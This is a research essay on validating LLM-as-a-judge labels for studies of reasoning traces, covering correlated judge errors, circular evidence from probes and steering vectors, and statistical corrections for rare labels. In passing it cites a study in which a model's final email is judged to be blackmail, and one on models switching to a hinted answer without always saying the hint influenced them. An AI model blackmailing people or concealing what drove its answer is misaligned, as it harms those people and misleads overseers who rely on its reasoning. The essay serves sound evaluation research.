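### What agreement between judges is worth

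Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of steps are consequential, and each of three judges flags half of those steps and 5% of the others. If the judges' errors are independent, about 95% of the steps that all three flag will be consequential. If all three always flag the same steps, the figure is 17%, the same as for one judge, even though the vote on each flagged step is still unanimous.

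Language models tend to make the same mistakes. On the 14,042 questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The gap may partly reflect the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

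Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a formula much like Cohen's kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two models assign to each option. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate. For questions with k options, and models that give the correct option average probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is

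c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ_p is about 0.28. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. More accurate judges may therefore be less independent of each other.

### The effective number of judges

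These measurements concern models answering questions. Studies from 2026 have measured the errors of models acting as judges, and summarise the results as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with equal variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Independent judges would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

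n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6, n_eff is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding more equally correlated judges would help very little, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

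The panel was also hardly more accurate than its best member (72.0% against 71.8%), and on two similar datasets it was less accurate. This comparison slightly understates the panel's usefulness, because the best member differed between datasets and a researcher would not have known in advance which one to use. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings, since people disagreed on many of the items.

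In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had correlations of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, and counted as about 1.4 independent judges. On the first dataset these three were 91–93% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

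Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but still on only 100 pairs. On one set of questions, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one. In 28% of samples, only the first test found a significant difference. On maths questions, the tests disagreed in this way at most 2% of the time, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the task.

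Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a vote. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the strong and weak judges shared few errors (a correlation of only 0.07). But on the same questions, the majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok together reached 93.3%.

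The number also depends on the kind of error counted. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) counts 32 judges as about two when it records only whether each label is right or wrong. It counts them as 2.3 to 3.8 when it measures how closely the panel reproduces the spread of human opinion, and as 4.2 to 6.5 when it measures the variety of the judges' errors.

Other studies support the general finding. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge and found they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. It could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading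 or unstated conventions among the human raters.

None of these studies measured correlated errors in decision-point labels. One reason to expect them is that the judges would all see the same cue words and the same ending. The three judges used by Li, Yang and colleagues agreed with one another in most cases, but their majority label seldom matched the algorithm's. Even a human consensus about which sentence influenced another was wrong more often than right.

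However, the judges in *C2-Faith* often missed different bad steps, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could raise the recognition rate above 98%. But accepting a flag from any judge would also combine their false alarms, which were already close to 30% for DeepSeek alone. Consequential steps are rare, so the extra false alarms could easily outweigh the gain.

### One judge selects the steps and scores them

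In a circular design, the evidence for a label depends on the judge that produced it. Suppose a judge marks the ten most important steps in a trace. The researchers delete those steps, have the model continue, and use the same judge to rate how much the reasoning has changed. If the judge is biased toward steps containing "Wait", it will mark those steps and then report a large change because the word is gone, even if the final answer is the same.

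The judge's earlier choice can also influence its later score directly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts to study how earlier scores in the prompt shifted new ones. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor adding an explicit warning reduced the shift, though the paper tested these on only one combination of model and task. Starting a fresh conversation with the same judge would remove this effect but would not change the judge's preferences.

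Using one model for two jobs is sometimes fairly harmless. In *Thought Branches*, GPT-4.1-mini both sorted the sentences into types and decided whether the final email was blackmail. A threat is easy to recognise, and errors in spotting one probably wouldn't favour a particular type of sentence. The overlap was more serious in Mittal and Arike's third task, where judges rated how complete a solution was after the researchers had removed some of its steps. GPT-4.1 was one of the judges and also supplied the reference scores, though it could see the missing steps when it did so. This does not seem to have improved its results much, since o4-mini's ratings were closer to the reference scores on average. But if GPT-4.1 generally underestimates the importance of a missing step, comparing ratings with its own reference scores can't reveal that.

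Researchers can make the same mistake without a judge if they pick the steps with the largest effects in a noisy causal test and report the effects from the same continuations. The effects will then look too large. Using separate continuations to pick the steps and to measure their effects avoids this. Du and colleagues did something similar for their conservative noise ceiling, taking the estimates from one half of the continuations and the labels from the other. Nikankin and colleagues faced a related problem when they took their first set of labels from the activation method.

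### A probe learns the judge's labels

Probes make circular evidence look especially convincing. Suppose a researcher has a judge label thousands of steps, trains a probe to predict the labels from activations, and tests it on steps it hasn't seen. Because the judge also labelled the test steps, a high score shows only that the probe has learned what the judge tends to flag, not that the model internally represents which steps matter.

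In this invented example, a test set contains 10,000 steps, and resampling identifies 200 of them as consequential. The judge and the probe each flag 500 steps, and 475 of these are the same.

| | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Consequential steps found | 50 | 48 |
| Consequential steps missed | 150 (75%) | 152 (76%) |
| Flags that are correct | 10% | 9.6% |

The judge and the probe give the same label to 99.5% of the steps (kappa 0.95), but both miss about three quarters of the consequential steps, and nine in ten of their flags are wrong. The judge's accuracy against the causal labels is 94%, lower than the 98% that a judge would score by flagging nothing.

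Testing on new steps prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising examples, but it doesn't correct for the judge's errors, because the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new steps. If the judge flags sentences that express doubt, the probe can score very well by detecting doubt, which activations encode, instead of decision points. A larger dataset labelled by the same judge would only make the probe better at copying the judge.

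Testing the probe on labels from another judge would help somewhat, because reproducing the first judge's individual quirks would no longer raise the probe's score. The score would still be inflated by any errors that the two judges share. If both are strong recent models, the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest there could be many shared errors.

The critics in Du and colleagues' study were also trained models, but their training and test labels came from continuations. Their low scores on correct answers were therefore informative in a way that the probe's high score in this example is not.

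### Steering vectors and the same annotator

A steering experiment tests more than a probe does, because researchers change the model and observe the effect. The evidence can still be partly circular if the same judge defines the behaviour and measures the change.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* used GPT-4o to divide the traces for 500 tasks into passages labelled by behaviour, such as backtracking. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations in its passages and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model worked on 50 new tasks, and measured the change in the share of tokens that showed the behaviour. The share of backtracking tokens rose when they added the backtracking vector and fell when they subtracted it.

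GPT-4o annotated the traces in these experiments, and the steered example in the appendix uses the same annotation format, so GPT-4o seems to have supplied both the labels used to build the vectors and the labels used to evaluate them. The prompt defines backtracking as deciding to change the approach. If GPT-4o also applies this label to sentences that begin with "Wait" but continue with the same approach, the vector would partly encode a tendency to write such sentences. Steering would then produce more of them, and GPT-4o would count them as backtracking, so the experiment would appear to succeed even if the steered model never changed its approach.

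The appendix contains some doubtful labels. In a trace about drawing cards, GPT-4o labelled "Let me write that down:" and "Let me calculate that:" as initializing, which the prompt defines as rephrasing the task and stating initial thoughts, but both sentences come after the model has started working on the problem. The researchers report occasional false positives and false negatives, and suggest using several models or human checks in future.

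The steering did change the text, because the same annotator found different amounts of each behaviour with and without it, but it is unclear what the vectors control. The study also has a check that depends less on GPT-4o. To choose which layer to steer, the researchers estimated how much adding each vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token predictions. GPT-4o's labels determined where they measured this change, but not how large it was. They also avoided early layers where the vectors were closely tied to particular tokens. But a large change in the predictions is not necessarily a change towards backtracking.

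*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested the worry about cue words more directly, using the logit lens to check whether vectors that induce backtracking only make words associated with it more likely. Vectors taken from a base model, before any training to reason, did not make those words more likely, yet they still induced backtracking in the reasoning model. Vectors from later layers directly raised the probability of those words but were less effective for steering. So steering for backtracking can apparently do more than insert "wait", though this doesn't show that the extra backtracking changed any answers.

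### Measuring the effect without the judge

A study can avoid circular evidence by measuring outcomes without the judge. A steering study, for example, could measure whether the final answer changed, or how many different answers the model proposed before it finished. Wang and colleagues used a judge to label segments, but measured the effect of their intervention by text length and answer accuracy.

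The same principle applies to step importance. Du and colleagues used gpt-5.4-mini to sort steps into types such as planning, self-checking and stating the final answer, then measured importance by resampling. The judge did not rate the steps' importance in this part of the study, so a bias toward one type could not by itself make that type look important.

This design produced results that a judge's opinion alone could not have supported. When Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly with thinking mode off, self-checks and steps that managed uncertainty were the most likely to be consequential, though they were rare. When it answered wrongly, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely to be consequential. With thinking mode on, calculations were also among the types most often consequential in correct traces. These findings are about types of step, so a judge can't use them to decide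 which particular self-check to flag.

Mistakes in the type labels still matter. If gpt-5.4-mini confuses planning with calculation at random, the two types will look more alike than they are. Hindsight could do more damage, because a judge that sees the whole trace might label a doubt as self-checking only if it led to a correction. Self-checks would then appear unusually important because of how the judge had sorted them, even if every measurement of importance was accurate. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the rest of the trace when the judge labels a step.

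## What validation a judge-based finding needs

Researchers use judge labels to support different kinds of claims, and the validation has to match the claim. People can check a claim about text, such as "The model announces a change of plan in 3% of its traces", by reading the traces. Checking a claim about the model's behaviour, such as "These steps changed the answer", requires a causal test. Some findings combine the two and need both kinds of validation, such as a report that self-checks change the answer more often than calculations do.

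It helps to write down the claim before validating the judge, because the claim determines which steps to sample and which of the judge's errors would most undermine the finding.

### Checking claims about the text

To validate a claim about the text, several people should independently label the same sample, using the definition in the judge's prompt and without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should exclude traces that the researchers used to refine the prompt.

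It is harder to say how much agreement is enough. People disagree with one another, so even an excellent judge won't match all of them, and the same kappa can be good on a difficult task and poor on an easy one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) deals with this by comparing the judge with the people it would replace. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

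1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin ε. The margin favours the judge because its labels cost less.
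4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

On nine of their ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

When labels are rare, a judge that finds none of them can pass the basic version of this test. Suppose three annotators all flag the same two steps out of 100, and the judge flags nothing. The judge ties with each annotator on 98 steps, so its share is 0.98 and the annotator's is 1. With a margin of 0.1, the judge passes easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and anyone using this test to validate decision-point labels should adopt it.

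*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly samples items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes. With the default settings, the judge passes if the test can rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, so the judge that flagged nothing would fail. Judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 47% with the best of five prompts for each combination. Some of that increase may be luck, since five prompts give a judge five chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

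Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators. This limitation matters little when people can reliably identify the property by reading the text, but it matters a lot for influence, which the participants in Levy and colleagues' study usually misjudged.

Validation on a small sample also leaves the precision of rare labels uncertain, as it did for d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. They could have also had people check a random sample of the traces that GPT-4o flagged. If people had confirmed 80 out of 100, the estimated precision would have been 80%, give or take about eight percentage points.

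### Why a good judge can be wrong about most of its flags

To support a claim about which steps influenced the answer, researchers need to run a causal test on a random sample of steps, including steps the judge did not flag. Testing only the flagged steps shows how many flags are right but not how many important steps the judge missed.

This example uses the base rate that Du and colleagues measured for their smallest model with thinking mode off, and the other numbers are invented. Of 1,000 steps, 18 are consequential. The judge flags 80% of these (its sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

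| | Consequential | Not consequential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14.4 | 98.2 | 112.6 |
| Not flagged | 3.6 | 883.8 | 887.4 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

precision = 14.4 / 112.6 ≈ 13%

When a judge flags four fifths of 18 consequential steps and a tenth of 982 ordinary ones, about 87% of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy of 89.8% is misleading, because a judge that never flagged anything would score 98.2%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.20.

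Higher sensitivity would hardly improve the judge's precision, which would still be only 15% if it found all 18 consequential steps. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.5% for half of its flags to be right at the original sensitivity.

The example also assumes a judge that is good by current standards. Its PR-AUC would be about 0.11, while the best untrained judge that Du and colleagues tested on similar data scored 0.065.

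A balanced test set would hide the problem. If half of the steps were consequential, the same judge would have a precision of 89% and a kappa of 0.70. Nikankin and colleagues tested Gemini on equal numbers of important and removable steps. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a researcher can't use the results to estimate what share of the flags in a complete trace are correct.

At 13% precision, the flags would be quite useful for choosing which steps to test causally, since a researcher could test 113 steps instead of 1,000 and still find 14 of the 18 decision points. They would be badly misleading if treated as a list of decision points without that test.

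### A judge with 80% accuracy and 36% precision

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and selected the traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, then decided whether each trace contained a statement that the hint had influenced the answer. The judge had to copy supporting passages from the trace, and its prompt listed cases that did not count, such as mentioning the professor but stating that the opinion made no difference.

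The researchers labelled 100 traces by hand and compared two judges' labels with their own. The counts in this table follow from the error rates the researchers report.

| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% | 84% |
| Precision | 36% | 80% | |
| Recall | 31% | 25% | 0% |

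The judge was less accurate than never flagging anything would have been. Its recall is also uncertain because the sample contained only 16 true cases. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 14% to 56%.

The errors did less damage than the precision suggests, because the study relied mainly on the negative labels. Of the 86 traces in which the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint, 75 (87%) really had none. That is only slightly better than the 84% that would come from calling every trace negative, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main tests on traces that contained no hint-related words at all. This removed most of the possible misses, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Other researchers could do the same by working out which kind of error threatens their conclusion, then repeating the analysis on cases where that error is unlikely.

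A judge that is more accurate on single traces can still give a worse estimate of the rate. The weaker judge flagged 14 traces, close to the true 16, because its false alarms nearly cancelled its misses. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes but flagged only 5, so its raw count would have given a rate less than a third of the true one.

### Simple rules the judge should beat

A judge's score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores of rules that don't require understanding the trace. Researchers should run at least four such rules on the same steps.

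- Random flags, at the same rate as the judge's. Their precision equals the base rate, so the judge in the example does about seven times better than chance.
- Position. This rule scores each step by how far into the trace it comes, after learning from other traces where the consequential steps tend to be. One model in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* usually committed early in its trace, so a rule that always pointed there might come fairly close.
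- Cue words. This rule flags every step with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" near its start. If the judge does no better, a text search could replace it.
- The last step, or the step that first states the answer. This can be a strong rule for wrong answers, where Du and colleagues call such steps "an easy proxy".

Du and colleagues compared their judges mainly with chance, so position or cue words could explain some of the best judge's small advantage.

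A study should report the difference between the judge and the best of these rules. Steps from the same trace are not independent, so a confidence interval for this difference should come from resampling whole traces.

### Robustness checks

Researchers can also change something that shouldn't affect the labels and check whether the labels and the finding based on them stay the same.

- Give the judge only the trace up to each step, then the whole trace. If its labels for early steps differ, it is using later text, and the whole-trace labels can't support a claim about live monitoring.
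- Hide the final answer. Researchers can cut the closing statement and replace earlier mentions of the answer with a placeholder. If a label disappears, it probably depended on knowing the outcome.
- Reword the prompt without changing the definition, and report how much the finding varies between versions.
- Use a judge from another model family. If the two judges disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement tells researchers less, since judges often share errors.

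Small changes in the labels can matter. If a reworded prompt made the judge in the example flag another 3% of the ordinary steps, the number of flags would rise by about a quarter, and nearly all the new ones would be wrong.

These checks can expose a bad judge, but a judge that passes them all may still be wrong. A judge that simply flagged every step beginning with "Wait" would pass the first three, and it would pass the fourth if the other judge did the same.

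### Correcting a rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula

Researchers who only need to know how many steps are consequential, not which ones, may be able to correct the judge's count even though most of its flags are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend doing this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests.

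Let θ be the true share of consequential steps. The share that the judge flags, p, combines correct flags and false alarms:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge flags 11.3% of the steps, more than six times the true share. The correction recovers the right figure:

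θ = (0.1126 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0126 / 0.70 = 1.8%

This calculation uses the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. Researchers have to estimate both from steps they have measured causally, and when the label is rare, small errors in specificity greatly change the corrected rate. If they estimated specificity at 91%, the corrected rate would be 3.2%. At 89% it would be 0.4%, and at 88% it would be −1.1%, which is impossible.

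Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. If the judge has labelled a very large number of steps, it reduces to

Var(θ) = [(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of ordinary and consequential steps in the measured sample. For a random sample of 1,000 steps, with m₀ = 982 and m₁ = 18, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the researchers ignored the judge and simply counted the consequential steps in the same sample, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. The correction removes the bias, but here it is a much worse use of the measurements than plain counting.

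The formula generally works best when the judge is accurate and the property is neither rare nor nearly universal. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a property found in 1.8% of steps, a judge whose sensitivity stayed at 80% would not quite meet that standard even with 99% specificity.

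### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the measured steps and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample:

θ = share of consequential steps in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in all steps − its flag rate in the sample)

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method, with λ fixed at 1. In each of its applications, treating a model's predictions as the truth produced a confidence interval that missed the true value. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

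Suppose the researchers measure 1,000 random steps and find 20 consequential ones, or 2.0%. The judge flags 12.5% of this sample but only 11.3% of all the steps, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many consequential steps. With λ = 1 the estimate falls to 0.8%, an overcorrection, because most of the extra flags are false alarms. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an approximate formula for the best weight:

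λ = θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p)], where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

With the numbers in the example, λ is about 0.12 and the estimate is 1.9%. A weak judge gets little weight, so it can't harm or improve the estimate much. The variance falls by about 9%, as if the researchers had measured 1,095 steps instead of 1,000. Fiedler notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ to be more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes-or-no labels.

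The judge can be more helpful in deciding which steps to measure. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a method that selects some items with a higher probability than others and then reweights the results. In large samples the estimate is unbiased however wrong the judge is. For example, the researchers could measure 500 flagged steps and 500 unflagged ones. They would expect to find about 64 consequential steps in the first group and 2 in the second:

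θ = 0.1126 × 64/500 + 0.8874 × 2/500 = 1.8%

The standard error is about 0.3 points. Random sampling would need about 1,900 steps to match that. But the result depends heavily on the unflagged group. If it contained 5 consequential steps instead of 2, the estimated rate would be 2.3%, and the judge's estimated sensitivity would fall from 80% to 62%. Researchers can only detect these misses by checking unflagged steps.

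### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that the measured sample resembles the rest of the data, though in different ways. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the base rate in the sample differs from that in the rest of the data. The Rogan–Gladen formula can handle a different base rate as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

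This matters for decision points because consequential steps were far less common in thinking mode, at about 0.5% of steps. Researchers couldn't use prediction-powered inference to correct a count for thinking traces based on a measured sample of ordinary traces. The Rogan–Gladen formula might fail too, because the judges that Du and colleagues tested did better on traces with wrong answers. If thinking mode produces fewer wrong answers, the judge's error rates will probably change.

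Comparisons between models are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler had a judge grade answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen formula, applied with the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++, with a separate sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval did not include the true difference.

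Fiedler recommends that researchers report the size of the measured sample, whether they used it for more than one model, and whether and how they corrected the judge's results. They should also report sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and the difference in J when they compare models. If these figures look bad, they should weaken the claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

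For rare labels, that list should also include precision. The judge in the example has a J of 0.70, higher than any judge in Fiedler's maths and biology comparisons, yet most of its flags are wrong. Both corrections depend on the causal labels being correct. If resampling misses many of the smaller effects, the corrected rate will be too low by the same proportion.

### What the measurements cost

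Detecting a change of 0.1 at an isolated step takes nearly 800 continuations, about 392 on each side of the step. Du and colleagues used 50 per step for complete traces. Testing 1,000 steps would take about 50,000 continuations if the steps formed complete traces and almost 800,000 if they were isolated.

For resampling, it is usually better to pick traces at random and measure every step in them, because the saving is much larger than the gain from letting the judge choose individual steps. Choosing steps makes more sense for deletion tests, which need only one or a few forced answers per step.

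A sample of 1,000 steps is enough to roughly estimate the base rate, but not the judge's sensitivity. With 18 consequential steps, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. To reduce this to 10 points, the researchers would need about 62 consequential steps, which means measuring about 3,400 steps with 170,000 continuations. At the lower base rate of thinking traces, they would need about 12,000 steps and 600,000 continuations. Steps from the same trace may be similar in ways that raise these numbers further.

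If a study has only a few thousand steps, researchers would do better to measure them all without a judge. Validating a judge becomes worthwhile when it will label far more steps than anyone could resample, as in the million traces that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched. Researchers can test the judge on the continuations that Du and colleagues published before generating new ones. A judge that can't beat the cue-word rule there is probably not worth validating on another model.

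Researchers who can't run a causal test can still make a claim about the text. The table gives the minimum evidence each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The traces contain a certain kind of step | Labels from three or more people on about 100 items, with precision and recall for that label |
| One model's traces contain more of these steps than another's | The same, with a separate sample for each model and a corrected rate |
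| The text first states the answer at this step | A hand check of a random sample of marked steps and of traces with no mark |
| The model had committed by this step | Forced answers at this step and at later ones |
| Flagged steps matter more than others on average | A causal test on random samples of flagged and unflagged steps, and a better result than the four simple rules |
| The judge finds most of the steps that matter | A causal test on every step of randomly chosen traces, with about 60 consequential steps in total |
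| This particular step changed the answer | A causal test of that step |
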